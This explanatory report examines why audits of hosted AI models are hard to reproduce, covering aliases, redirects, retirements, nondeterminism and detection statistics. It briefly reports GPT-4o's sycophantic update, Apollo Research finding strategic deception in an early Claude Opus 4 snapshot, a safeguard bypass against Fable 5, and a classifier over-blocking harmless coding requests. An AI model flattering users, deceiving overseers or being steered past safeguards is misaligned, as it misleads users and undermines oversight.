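# Model snapshots, retirement schedules and the reproducibility of AI audits

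## What does an auditor need to stay fixed?

An AI audit is an examination of an AI system by someone who did not build it. An auditor might measure how often a chatbot refuses legitimate medical questions, or how much help it gives with a cyberattack. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets a demanding standard, in which outsiders with deep access to non-public information evaluate a developer's systems and verify its safety and security claims. Many auditors have much less access. They open an account, send prompts to a model running on the developer's computers, and score the responses.

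The developer therefore controls the model under test. It can change the model from one week to the next, and eventually shuts it down. La Malfa, Petrov and colleagues (2023), in *Language-Models-as-a-Service*, pointed out that once OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, removed GPT-3.5-legacy from its list of models on 11 May 2023, nobody could repeat experiments run on it only weeks before. Readers had only the old data and whatever trust they placed in the method.

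### From prompt to answer

A hosted language model uses its weights, the numbers it learned in training, to assign a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. An auditor uses the weights only indirectly, through a program that sends requests to an API, the programming interface that gives outsiders access to the model. Each request contains a prompt, some settings and the name of a model.

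The provider's servers match the model name in a request to a set of weights. The model that answers may have a different name. For example, requests for `gpt-5.6` go to `gpt-5.6-sol`, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*.

A model's answers depend on its weights and also on the serving setup, which includes hardware, software, numerical precision, default settings, hidden instructions and safety filters. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) adds web search and user customisation to the list, and concludes that an outsider cannot separate the language model's contribution from that of the system around it. The same weights can reach customers in quite different forms. Anthropic explained at launch that its Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted for Mythos 5.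 On Fable 5, a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered questions on certain topics.

Answers also vary by chance, because most systems draw the next token at random, weighted by the probabilities, instead of always taking the most likely one. A setting called temperature controls how those probabilities are spread. Near zero, almost all the probability falls on the top candidate, and higher values spread it out. Auditors have often set temperature to zero in the hope of getting identical answers. That never quite worked on shared servers, partly because a provider processes many customers' requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch can slightly change the arithmetic. Setting the temperature at all is also becoming harder. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists temperature among the settings removed from the API version of 21 October 2026, which returns an error if a request includes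 it.

### One model and its names

`gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` is a snapshot, one fixed version of a model. OpenAI's reference page, *GPT-4.1*, lists it under the alias `gpt-4.1`. An alias is a general name that the provider can point to a newer snapshot. Requesting the dated name instead is called pinning. Pinning makes little difference for GPT-4.1, since the page lists only one snapshot. GPT-4o had three, from May, August and November 2024, so a request for plain `gpt-4o` could reach different versions depending on when it arrived.

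On 14 October 2026 OpenAI deprecated `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14`, meaning it announced that it would switch the model off. Retirement, which OpenAI calls "shutdown", follows on 14 January 2027, when requests stop reaching the model. The three months in between are the notice period. OpenAI recommends `gpt-6-luna` as the successor.

Anthropic deprecated Claude Sonnet 4.5 (`claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`) on 30 September 2026 and retired it, along with its alias `claude-sonnet-4-5`, on 30 November. Requests for the model now return a "not found" error.

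Conventions differ on whether a fixed snapshot has a date in its name. Anthropic's model names have no date from the Claude 4.6 generation onward, but its *Model IDs and versioning* describes `claude-sonnet-4-6` as a single fixed snapshot, whereas the similarly named `claude-sonnet-4-5` was an alias. Auditors have to look up the rule for each provider, and the documentation is patchy. *Silent Updates* (2026) found that all nine providers it surveyed exposed versioned names, but only five documented a snapshot that customers could pin, and only two published a central list of which snapshot each alias currently referred to.

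### What counts as the same result

Scientists disagree on what "reproducible" means. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (Gundersen, 2020) surveyed well over a dozen definitions, many of them incompatible, and traced part of the confusion to the word "result". It split the word into three parts: the outcome of an experiment, the analysis of that outcome and the interpretation of the analysis. In an audit, the outcome is the text the model returned, the analysis is a number computed from the text, such as a refusal rate, and the interpretation is the conclusion. An audit could therefore be called reproducible if the model returns the same text again, if the rate is the same within random error, or if a second auditor reaches the same conclusion.

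Identical words are the hardest of these to get. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, sent a hosted model 100 requests, each to rank ten candidates, and repeated them exactly the next day. Twenty-two of the rankings changed, but the top candidate stayed the same 95% of the time, and pairs of candidates kept the same order 98.6% of the time. These results would fail a test for identical output but would probably pass a test of the average preference between two candidates.

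Most audits report something closer to an average than to a single answer. If the complaint is that a model refuses too many medical questions, the refusal rate matters, or a conclusion based on it, such as that the model refuses more often than another model or more often than a hospital can accept. The wording of each refusal matters little. The exact words do matter when the finding is one particular answer, such as a private person's home address, because they are the evidence.

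An audit's conclusion can stay the same when the measured rate changes. If the acceptable limit is 5%, refusal rates of 12% and 15% lead to the same verdict. But a conclusion can also change even if none of the models do. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) ranked eight models by how consistently they recovered the structure of a prompt, then recalculated the ranking many times on random resamples of the prompts. The last-place model stayed last in 99% of the resamples, but the first-place model stayed first in only 68%. Switching to another defensible rule for merging repeated measurements changed four of the eight rows. Rerunning an audit can't fix a conclusion that the first run didn't properly support.

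### Repeating an audit of 1,000 prompts

Take an invented audit. In March an auditor sends 1,000 questions about medicines and household chemicals to a hosted model and counts 120 refusals, a rate of 12%. In September a second auditor wants to replicate the finding, that is, to run the same test again and check whether the rate recurs within expected random variation. Four conditions have to hold:

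- The weights still exist.
- The second auditor can reach them.
- The provider serves them the same way as in March.
- The first auditor kept the prompts, settings and scoring rules, and the exact name of the model.

Suppose they all hold, and the second auditor counts 126 refusals. The standard error of a rate *p* over *n* prompts, roughly the typical size of its chance error, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which gives 1.03 percentage points for March and 1.05 for September. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the usual method for comparing two scores, which is to divide their difference by the combined error, the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. Here the difference is 0.6 points and the combined error is 1.47, so the ratio is 0.4. By convention, a ratio below 1.96 is compatible with chance, so the finding stands.

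Because both auditors used the same questions, their results can be compared question by question, which is a more sensitive test. Suppose 18 questions went from answered to refused and 12 went the other way. Only those 30 questions provide evidence of change, and the net shift of 6 divided by √30 is 1.1, still too small to count as a real difference. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends such paired comparisons wherever they are practical, and the gain in sensitivity can be large. With 30 changed answers, a net rise of 12 refusals would count as a real difference, while the unpaired test needs a rise of 30. Pairing only works if the first auditor saved the score for every question, not just the total.

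Now suppose the first auditor requested an alias, and in June the provider pointed it to a newer snapshot. This is substitution, where the same name starts to return a different model. The second auditor counts 70 refusals, a drop of 5 points, which is nearly four times the combined error. The March weights may still be available under their dated name, but nobody recorded that name. The same omission occurs in published work. In *From Mutation to Medication* (2026), a study of whether clinical language models take account of genetic resistance to drugs, the researchers requested hosted models by undated alias and could not determine afterwards which snapshots had answered. They had only the collection dates and the raw responses. Keeping a record takes little effort, since many APIs return a model name with each answer, and Zhu and Zhang treat logging it on every call as mandatory.

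A provider can also change how it serves a model without changing the weights. Suppose both auditors pin the same snapshot, but over the summer the provider puts a new safety filter in front of it, and refusals rise to 190. The second auditor can still reach the weights, and the records are complete. Whether anyone can detect the change depends on what the auditors saved. Several current Claude models come with safety classifiers, which are separate components that can decline a request. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the response then carries a field marking the refusal. An auditor who logs this field can count the filter's refusals separately from those the model wrote itself. If the auditor's software automatically retries declined requests on a second model, some of the 1,000 answers will come from that model instead. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* describes how Inspect, the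 UK AI Security Institute's evaluation tool, records which model served each answer, partly for this reason.

Good records don't make an audit repeatable once the model is retired. The second auditor has the prompts, the settings and the dated name, but all 1,000 requests return errors. The weights may well survive, since Anthropic, for one, has committed to preserving its models' weights long term, but they are of little use to an auditor who can't access them. Running the questions on the successor measures only the successor's refusal rate. If that rate is also 12%, the two models may share a trait or the match may be a coincidence, and the auditor can't tell which from the rate alone.

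The auditor fully controls only the record of the audit. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators, advises keeping full logs of inputs and outputs together with the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code, the prompt templates and the scoring configuration, and documenting whether safeguards were on. Scoring is easy to overlook. Auditors often use another language model to sort answers into refusals and non-refusals, and if that model is also hosted, its provider can change or retire it too. If the raw answers are on file, someone can at least score them again.

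### Open weights

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, stay available as long as somebody keeps a copy and has the machines to run it. But results can still depend on how the model is served. Zhu and Zhang ran an open-weight judge on their own server, with software meant to give the same output however requests were batched. Repeated rankings agreed 98.7% of the time when the server was quiet, and 89% of the time when it was handling eight other streams of requests. Auditors who rent access to an open model also depend on the provider to keep offering it. Sarkar tested eight open models through a commercial host, which withdrew four of them within ten weeks, so nobody can rerun the study as specified. Publishers can also update open weights or take them down. Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to note where and when they downloaded a model and, if they have the resources,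 to store a copy.

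## When does a model name come to mean a different model?

An auditor who records a model's exact name still depends on the provider to keep using that name for the same weights. Providers move aliases to newer snapshots, send requests for a retired model to its successor, and update chat products without showing a version number. Their documentation gives some idea of which names are safe to rely on.

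### What providers promise

OpenAI tells customers that a snapshot locks in one version "so that performance and behavior remain consistent". *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's reference page for a model it released in September 2026, repeats this promise. The page's list of available snapshots and aliases has only one entry, the undated `gpt-6-astra`, which is also the default snapshot. Customers have no more specific name to request, and OpenAI doesn't say on the page whether it could later use that name for a newer version.

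Anthropic is more explicit, writing that for any model ID "the underlying model remains constant for the lifetime of that ID" and that updated versions get a new ID. The guarantee doesn't cover the serving setup or the older short aliases. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Models overview* said that those aliases typically moved to a new snapshot within a week of its release. An auditor who used an alias during that week could have tested two models without noticing.

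Google has aliases with "latest" in the name, so users can at least expect the model to change. `gemini-flash-latest` switched to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash on 21 January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May, according to the API release notes from Google (2026). A name with a version number, such as `gemini-3.7-flash`, looks more stable, but Google has also redirected several names of this kind to different models.

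*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) examined the public documents of five developers and one hosting company in October 2026. In Facchini's reading, Mistral, a French developer, warns users of its aliases that changes can affect them without notice. Four of the six companies offered pinned names, but only Anthropic promised a fixed model with no exceptions other than the serving setup. None of the contracts guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same. Facchini was the only person to classify the passages, with help from a language model, but others can check the classification against the published list of passages.

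### When an alias moves

OpenAI's `chat-latest` gives API customers the model that ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI introduced it in May 2026 and updated it on 28 May, 24 June, 6 August and 7 October. The changelog gives the date of each update but no dated name for the new model. It also calls `chat-latest` a "snapshot", although the model behind it changes regularly. The description of that model has changed too, from the latest "Instant" model in ChatGPT in June to the latest model available to paying users by October.

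OpenAI changed which model earlier names of this type referred to, even when the names included a version number. For example, it released `gpt-5.3-chat-latest` on 3 March 2026 and pointed it to a newer model 13 days later.

Ordinary OpenAI aliases are easier to trace if the auditor saved the dated model name returned with each response. Otherwise it is hard to work out when an alias started pointing to a different snapshot. In *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked when `gpt-4o` had switched to the August 2024 snapshot. Another user posted a table of aliases and their current targets, but without the dates they had changed. The current target is of little help in identifying a model tested last spring, so an auditor needs that history.

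It can also be unclear what happens to an alias when its snapshot retires. OpenAI's *Deprecations* often lists an alias and its snapshot together. For example, `o1` and `o1-2024-12-17` had the same shutdown date. But it lists only the dated names for the GPT-5 models due to shut down on 11 December 2026. In *Clarification needed*, another forum post, a developer asked whether `gpt-5-mini` would outlive `gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07`, and if so, what it would point to. Another user replied that the short name only points to the dated model. If OpenAI kept the short name, it would have to point it to something else.

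### Redirects at Google

Google made Gemini 3.7 Flash generally available on 13 August 2026 and released Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September. On 8 October, eight weeks after 3.7 Flash's release, Google deprecated it and announced that requests for `gemini-3.7-flash` now went to `gemini-3.8-flash`. An auditor who ran half of a test on `gemini-3.7-flash` on 7 October and the other half on 9 October would have tested two different models.

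How much this matters depends on the test. Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* compares the two models on several benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work on a computer's command line, the score rose from 81.6% to 90.8%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, it fell from 45.7% to 45.4%, so an auditor using that benchmark might not have suspected a change.

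In an audit for bias, Facchini had models play a venture investor and measured how much more money they gave to founders from elite universities. The gap was 0.41 standard deviations with 3.7 Flash in September and 0.61 with 3.8 Flash in October, and the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. Facchini treated the two as different models, but an auditor who kept requesting the old name and missed Google's notice would have concluded that one model had become more biased within five weeks.

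If Google had simply switched the old model off, the auditor would have known at once. Google says that a request for a retired model on its cloud platform typically returns a 404 ("not found") error. Developers notice these errors quickly, as in *Production pipeline broken after Gemini 3 Flash Preview stopped working*, a complaint on Google's forum. A redirect prevents this breakage, which helps customers who only need a working chatbot, but it gives an auditor 1,000 plausible answers from the wrong model.

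According to Facchini, Google disclosed the October redirect in its changelog but not in the model's responses. Facchini bases this on documents and does not report testing what the API returned for the old name. Comparing the model name in each response with the name in the request is still worthwhile because a difference would reveal the redirect, but auditors still need to check the changelog if the names match.

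The second case took longer. In June 2026, Google's *Gemini deprecations* gave 16 October as the earliest shutdown date for `gemini-2.5-pro` and `gemini-2.5-flash`, and defined a shut-down model as "completely turned off". On 18 September Google announced instead that the 2.5 models were not deprecated and that it would serve them until further notice, but only to people who had actively used them before. This already hindered replication, because a second auditor with a new account could not use the models. On 2 November Google deprecated both models after all and scheduled automatic rerouting for 1 December.

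The rerouting went ahead. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which copies Google's announcements, has a notice dated 1 December that puts it into effect that day. The targets match those that TecAdmin (2026), a technical website, had collected from Google's deprecation page in November. Google has redirected other names this year and has announced at least one more:

| Name in the request | Model that answers | Since |
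|---|---|---|
| `gemini-3-pro-preview` | `gemini-3.1-pro-preview` | 9 March 2026 |
| `gemini-3.5-flash` | `gemini-3.6-flash` | 8 October 2026 |
| `gemini-3.7-flash` | `gemini-3.8-flash` | 8 October 2026 |
| `gemini-2.5-pro` | `gemini-3.8-flash` | 1 December 2026 |
| `gemini-2.5-flash` | `gemini-3.5-flash-lite` | 1 December 2026 |
| `gemini-4-argon` | `gemini-4-carbon` | due 15 December 2026 |

The December redirects change the product line as well as the generation. Requests for a Pro model now go to a Flash model, and requests for a Flash model go to a Flash-Lite model. Google charges the new model's rates, so an auditor may first notice the change on the bill. The replacements don't support some of the old settings, including temperature. An auditor may therefore have to rewrite the original test script, so that the request changes as well as the model.

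A model name that includes a date can still come to mean a different model. In May 2025 Google began answering requests for `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25` with the version from 6 May, so users who thought they had pinned the March preview got the later model.

### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known attempt to measure how a new model version changes test results. It compares the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same tasks. At the end of June, OpenAI moved the alias `gpt-4` from the March version to the June version.

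GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether a number was prime fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. GPT-4 directly answered 21% of a set of sensitive questions in March and 5% in June. The share of its programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Both models improved slightly on a set of visual puzzles. Many readers took the paper as proof that GPT-4 had got worse.

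Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 Getting Worse over Time?*, replied that the paper showed a change in behaviour rather than a loss of capability. The prime test used only prime numbers. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 called nearly all of them prime and the June version called nearly all of them composite. Neither version was working out the answer, so with only primes in the test, a change in the default guess looked like a collapse in accuracy. The code result had a similar explanation. The June version put formatting marks around its code, which a chat window displays neatly but which stop the code from running as it stands. The original test counted this as failure without checking whether the code inside was correct.

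Chen and colleagues revised the paper later that year. With the formatting marks removed, 70% of the June version's programming answers passed, more than in March, so the criticism of the code test was right. On an even mix of primes and composites, GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%, though this was a smaller drop than first reported. The researchers attributed it partly to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when asked. The 84% figure is hard to reconcile with the claim that the March version was only guessing, so the two sides' results on composites don't fully agree.

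Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that a change in a model's behaviour can matter a great deal to people who have built software around how it used to behave. It can also matter to auditors. If an audit finds that a model answers 21% of sensitive questions, a later fall to 5% makes that finding out of date, whether or not the model is still able to answer the questions it no longer answers.

This argument made progress because both versions were still available under dated names, `gpt-4-0314` and `gpt-4-0613`, so critics could put new questions to the old model. They no longer can, because OpenAI ended access to `gpt-4-0314` on 26 March 2026. It scheduled `gpt-4-0613` to follow on 23 October.

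### ChatGPT and the GPT-4o rollback

Users of a chat app have even less information than API customers about which model they are using, because the app often shows a product label and no snapshot. On 17 December 2025, Google replaced the model behind the Gemini app's "Fast" mode. Jetstream's *Gemini 3 Flash* (2025) reported that "Thinking" mode also changed, from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3 Flash. Both modes kept their names. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced an update to GPT-5.5 Instant, which also kept its name.

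The most notorious update of this kind came on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that was strikingly sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed bad ideas and validated their anger and doubts. OpenAI began restoring an earlier version on 28 April. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), it explained that its automated evaluations and trials with users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update anyway.

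Outsiders can no longer query that version through any public OpenAI model name. The three dated GPT-4o snapshots in the API all predate the update. The only other candidate was `chatgpt-4o-latest`, an alias that followed the version in ChatGPT and let developers test OpenAI's latest chat improvements. If it followed ChatGPT closely that week, API customers could have reached the sycophantic model for a few days. After the rollback, the same name would have led to a different version. OpenAI retired the name on 17 February 2026 and recommended switching to `gpt-5.1-chat-latest`, which it shut down in July.

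OpenAI may well have kept the model's weights, but nobody outside the company can send the model new prompts, as Narayanan and Kapoor did with the March version of GPT-4. Researchers who want to know how sycophantic the model was have to work from saved conversations and OpenAI's own account. The same question bears on lawsuits over GPT-4o.

### When the tested version never came out

Sometimes a published result comes from a model that the public could never use. In December 2024 ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs a set of abstract visual puzzles called ARC-AGI, tested a preview of OpenAI's o3. The preview scored 75.7% on the first version of the puzzles, and 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much computation. News reports described these scores as a sudden jump in what AI could do.

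OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and ARC Prize tested it again. The released model scored 41% on its low reasoning setting and 53% on medium. On high, it left too many tasks unfinished for ARC Prize to report a reliable score. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that this was a different model from the preview. The released model used less computation at every setting, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. Its training had not included ARC-AGI data, whereas the preview had trained on part of the public puzzle set. With so many differences, the drop in score can't be attributed to any one of them.

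The December result was a real measurement, but it is weak evidence about the o3 that customers got. The two models share a name, so a reader who finds "o3: 87.5%" in an old article can easily attribute the score to the released model. The released snapshot, `o3-2025-04-16`, is due to leave the API on 11 December 2026.

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick caused more of a scandal. When Meta released this open-weight model on 5 April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417, enough for second place, on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Meta's announcement mentioned that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version", which Meta had optimised for conversation. The weights that people could download were different, and when LMArena added the downloadable model a few days later, it came 32nd.

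LMArena responded that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests so that people could judge the answers. Many of those answers were long, chatty and full of emojis. The released weights, which anyone could download, behaved differently, and only Meta had the weights that earned the score. Singh and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private variants that Meta had tested on LMArena in the run-up to Llama 4 in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. A developer that tests many variants and reports only the best result will tend to get an inflated score even if the variants are equally good, because some score well by luck.

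Outside safety evaluators face a milder form of the same problem. Developers often give them a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) because the final version doesn't exist yet. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined an early snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in 2025. It found more strategic deception than in any other frontier model it had studied, and advised against releasing that snapshot.

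Anthropic kept training the model and released a later snapshot in May 2025. It wrote in the system card, the report it publishes alongside a model, that it had largely fixed the problems. Testing before release is supposed to reveal problems early enough to act on, as it did here. But the system card includes no Apollo result for the snapshot customers received, so the evidence that the model became less deceptive comes from Anthropic's own tests.

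## Does a dated snapshot always behave the same?

Pinning a dated snapshot fixes the model's weights at most. Anthropic makes the firmest promise about its model names, but it warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around a model can change and occasionally alter its behaviour. It tells customers that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause of an unexpected difference in a previously stable model.

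Answers to the same prompt also vary when nobody has updated the model, even at temperature zero. An auditor needs to know how large this variation is before concluding that a difference in answers means the model has changed.

### Why identical requests get different answers

At temperature zero the server picks the most probable token every time, but rounding errors can affect which token that is. When computers add, they keep a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order of the additions can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. The chips that run language models make much smaller rounding errors, but they add up very long lists of numbers for every token.

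A server that received exactly the same set of requests again would return exactly the same answers. Many engineers had blamed the varying order of addition on parallel hardware, reasoning that a chip splits a sum among many cores and adds the numbers in the order the cores finish. In September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that this isn't the main cause. Running a language model normally involves no operations in which the finishing order matters. When the company's engineers repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data, they got exactly the same result every time.

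In practice, the set of requests a server processes together is always different. Its software splits up the sums differently for small and large batches to keep all the cores busy. Batch size depends on traffic, so one customer's answer depends slightly on other customers' requests.

The rounding differences usually don't change which token is chosen, because the top token leads by a wide margin. But when two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can swap them, and the rest of the text then diverges because each token depends on the ones before it. Thinking Machines Lab gave an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. All the answers matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After 1,000 tokens there were 80 different answers, and the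 most common appeared only 78 times. Longer answers have more chances to diverge, and Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on its cloud, warns customers that raising the output limit generally makes responses less repeatable.

The engineers then rewrote the relevant operations so that the order of addition no longer depended on batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The new operations were slower. On a smaller model, a job of 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. Later that month, LMSYS announced a version of the method for SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). Such software isn't always perfectly repeatable, as Zhu and Zhang found when they put their own server under load. The guarantee of identical answers also covers only one combination of chip and software version,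 so a provider that moves a model to newer chips may change some of its answers.

Customers of closed models can't make these fixes themselves. Michaelov and colleagues note that closed APIs don't offer fully deterministic generation and that their providers rarely if ever disclose the hardware, software versions or numerical precision they use.

Most of this noise cancels out in an average such as a refusal rate. But a lasting change in how the model is served, such as a stricter filter or lower numerical precision, can shift the average. Adding prompts then only measures the new average more precisely.

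One way to distinguish drift from instability is to measure how much a result varies within a single session. In Facchini's investment test, `gpt-5.6-sol`'s gap in favour of elite universities grew from 0.27 to 0.42 standard deviations between the first and second halves of one run. The gap for the whole run fell from 0.34 to 0.17 five weeks later, which Facchini attributed to the model's instability rather than to drift.

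### Three bugs in unchanged models

After users complained that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch in 2024, Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that tens of thousands of identical servers loaded the same unchanging file and ran the same software. Clinton saw no place "where drift could happen", according to the statement, which the programmer Simon Willison reposted.

By the summer of 2025, Anthropic was serving Claude on three families of chips, made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping software bugs that made answers worse that summer, even though the models stayed the same.

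| Bug | What went wrong | Models and dates in 2025 | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Ordinary requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | Sonnet 4, from 5 August; fix released 4 September | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Output corruption | Servers gave high probability to tokens that made no sense in context | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25–28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August–2 September | Not published |
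| Token-selection bug | The search for the most probable tokens sometimes missed the best one | Haiku 3.5, late August–4 September; possibly Opus 3 (until 12 September) and Sonnet 4 | Not published |

The routing error was small until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones. The 16% peak came two days later. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Once a request had reached the wrong server, follow-up requests tended to go there too, so some users had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. An auditor who tests long conversations could also get a run of bad answers.

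Results also depended on where the auditor bought access. On Amazon's Bedrock platform, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's cloud it stayed below 0.0004%. The output corruption, which could put Thai or Chinese characters into an English answer, didn't affect those platforms.

The token-selection bug began with a mismatch in numerical precision. Claude's probabilities were 16-bit numbers, but the compiler for Google's chips converted some steps to 32 bits to save time. Different steps could then rank different tokens as the most probable, and the top candidate sometimes vanished. Anthropic had worked around this problem in December 2024. In August 2025 it removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the cause, but the removal exposed a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the top tokens. The shortcut failed only with certain batch sizes and model configurations,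 and the same prompt could fail on one request and work on the next.

The repair also changed how the models were served. Anthropic replaced the shortcut with an exact search and moved some operations to 32-bit precision. It noted that this might slightly alter which unlikely tokens a model could choose, so the models may not have returned exactly to their July behaviour.

Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic didn't open its investigation until towards the end of the month. It hadn't detected the problem in its own evaluations, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Outside auditors could easily have missed it too. If misrouted requests had been refused 24% of the time instead of 12%, the overall refusal rate would have risen by only 1.9 percentage points in the worst hour, when 16% of requests were misrouted. With 1,000 prompts per date, that is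 too small a rise to distinguish from chance. When only 0.8% of requests were misrouted, as at first, the rise would have been about 0.1 percentage points.

### Changes that providers make on purpose

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended it three days later, when the US government placed it under export controls. Amazon researchers had found a technique for bypassing the model's safeguards and getting it to identify software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new safety classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and brought the model back on 1 July. Facchini classifies this as a serving change, with a new filter around the same weights.

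Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, users get a notice and Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. An auditor who tested Fable 5 on programming tasks on 10 June and again on 2 July would therefore probably have got more answers from Opus 4.8 in July than in June. Government testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined both the old and the new safeguards. Members of the public could make the same comparison only if they had run their prompts in the three days before the suspension.

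Most serving changes are harder to date. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it might update the numerical configuration of its infrastructure "a few times a year", and that outputs might differ as a result. Facchini reviewed six companies' documents and found that only two, OpenAI and Anthropic, acknowledged that such changes might affect outputs. Of the changes they described, only the return of Fable 5 had a date.

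### Fingerprints in responses

For a while, OpenAI let customers see some of these updates. Its *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) introduced `seed`, a number customers could send that was intended to make the random draws repeatable, and `system_fingerprint`, a short code returned with each response that identified the current combination of weights, infrastructure and other configuration. If the code differed between two dates, a customer had reason to expect different outputs.

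New weights, a new numerical setting or a change in the customer's own request settings would each produce a different fingerprint, so the fingerprint does not identify what changed. Its definition does not mention safety filters, so an auditor can't assume that a new filter would change the fingerprint.

Answers can also differ when the fingerprint stays the same. In its own demonstration, OpenAI asked five times for a short news item about a journey to Mars, using the same seed and a temperature of zero. The fingerprint was the same each time, but the five requests produced four different texts.

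OpenAI is now phasing out both fields. In November 2026, its API reference page *Create chat completion* still described `seed` and `system_fingerprint` but marked them as deprecated. The page's sample response from GPT-6.2 Astra contains no fingerprint. According to a user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, OpenAI steers new projects towards a newer API, Responses, which has no seed setting. Auditors who still receive fingerprints may as well save them, since a different fingerprint in response to an identical request is evidence from the provider that something has changed.

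### How an outsider can detect a change

Without help from the provider, an auditor can send the same prompts at regular intervals and compare the results. The number of prompts depends on how small a change the auditor wants to catch. Suppose a model refuses 10% of requests, and the auditor wants to notice if the rate rises to 15%. By convention, the auditor accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, counting apparent rises and falls alike, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size. These two choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 on the normal curve. The number of prompts needed on each date is then

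*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.15 − 0.10)²

= 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025

≈ 682.

So the auditor needs about 680 prompts per date, or 1,360 in all. Smaller changes take many more prompts to detect, because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates. Detecting a rise from 10% to 12.5% takes about 2,500 prompts per date, and a rise from 10% to 11% takes nearly 15,000. The formula treats the two sets of answers as independent, so a paired comparison can often use fewer prompts.

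An auditor who runs this test every week on a model that never changes should expect two or three false alarms a year. A stricter threshold reduces them but requires more prompts.

Refusal counts use only one bit of information from each answer. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the texts themselves. Their method is a two-sample test, which asks whether two collections of answers could plausibly have come from the same source. It relies on a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

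MMD = E[*k*(*a*, *a*′)] + E[*k*(*b*, *b*′)] − 2E[*k*(*a*, *b*)]

Here *a* and *a*′ are two March answers to a prompt, *b* and *b*′ are two September answers to the same prompt, and E is the average over all such pairs and prompts. The function *k* measures how similar two answers are. Gao and colleagues got the best results with a simple version that counts the positions at which both answers have the same token.

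If nothing has changed, a March answer resembles a September answer as much as it resembles another March answer, and the terms cancel out. Suppose two answers from the same month match in 20 positions on average. If answers from different months also match in 20, the MMD is 20 + 20 − 40 = 0. If they match in only 14, it is 20 + 20 − 28 = 12. The published figures are much smaller because the paper rescales *k*. To check whether a value could be due to chance, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two months many times, recalculating the MMD each time. If the real MMD is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones, the test reports a change.

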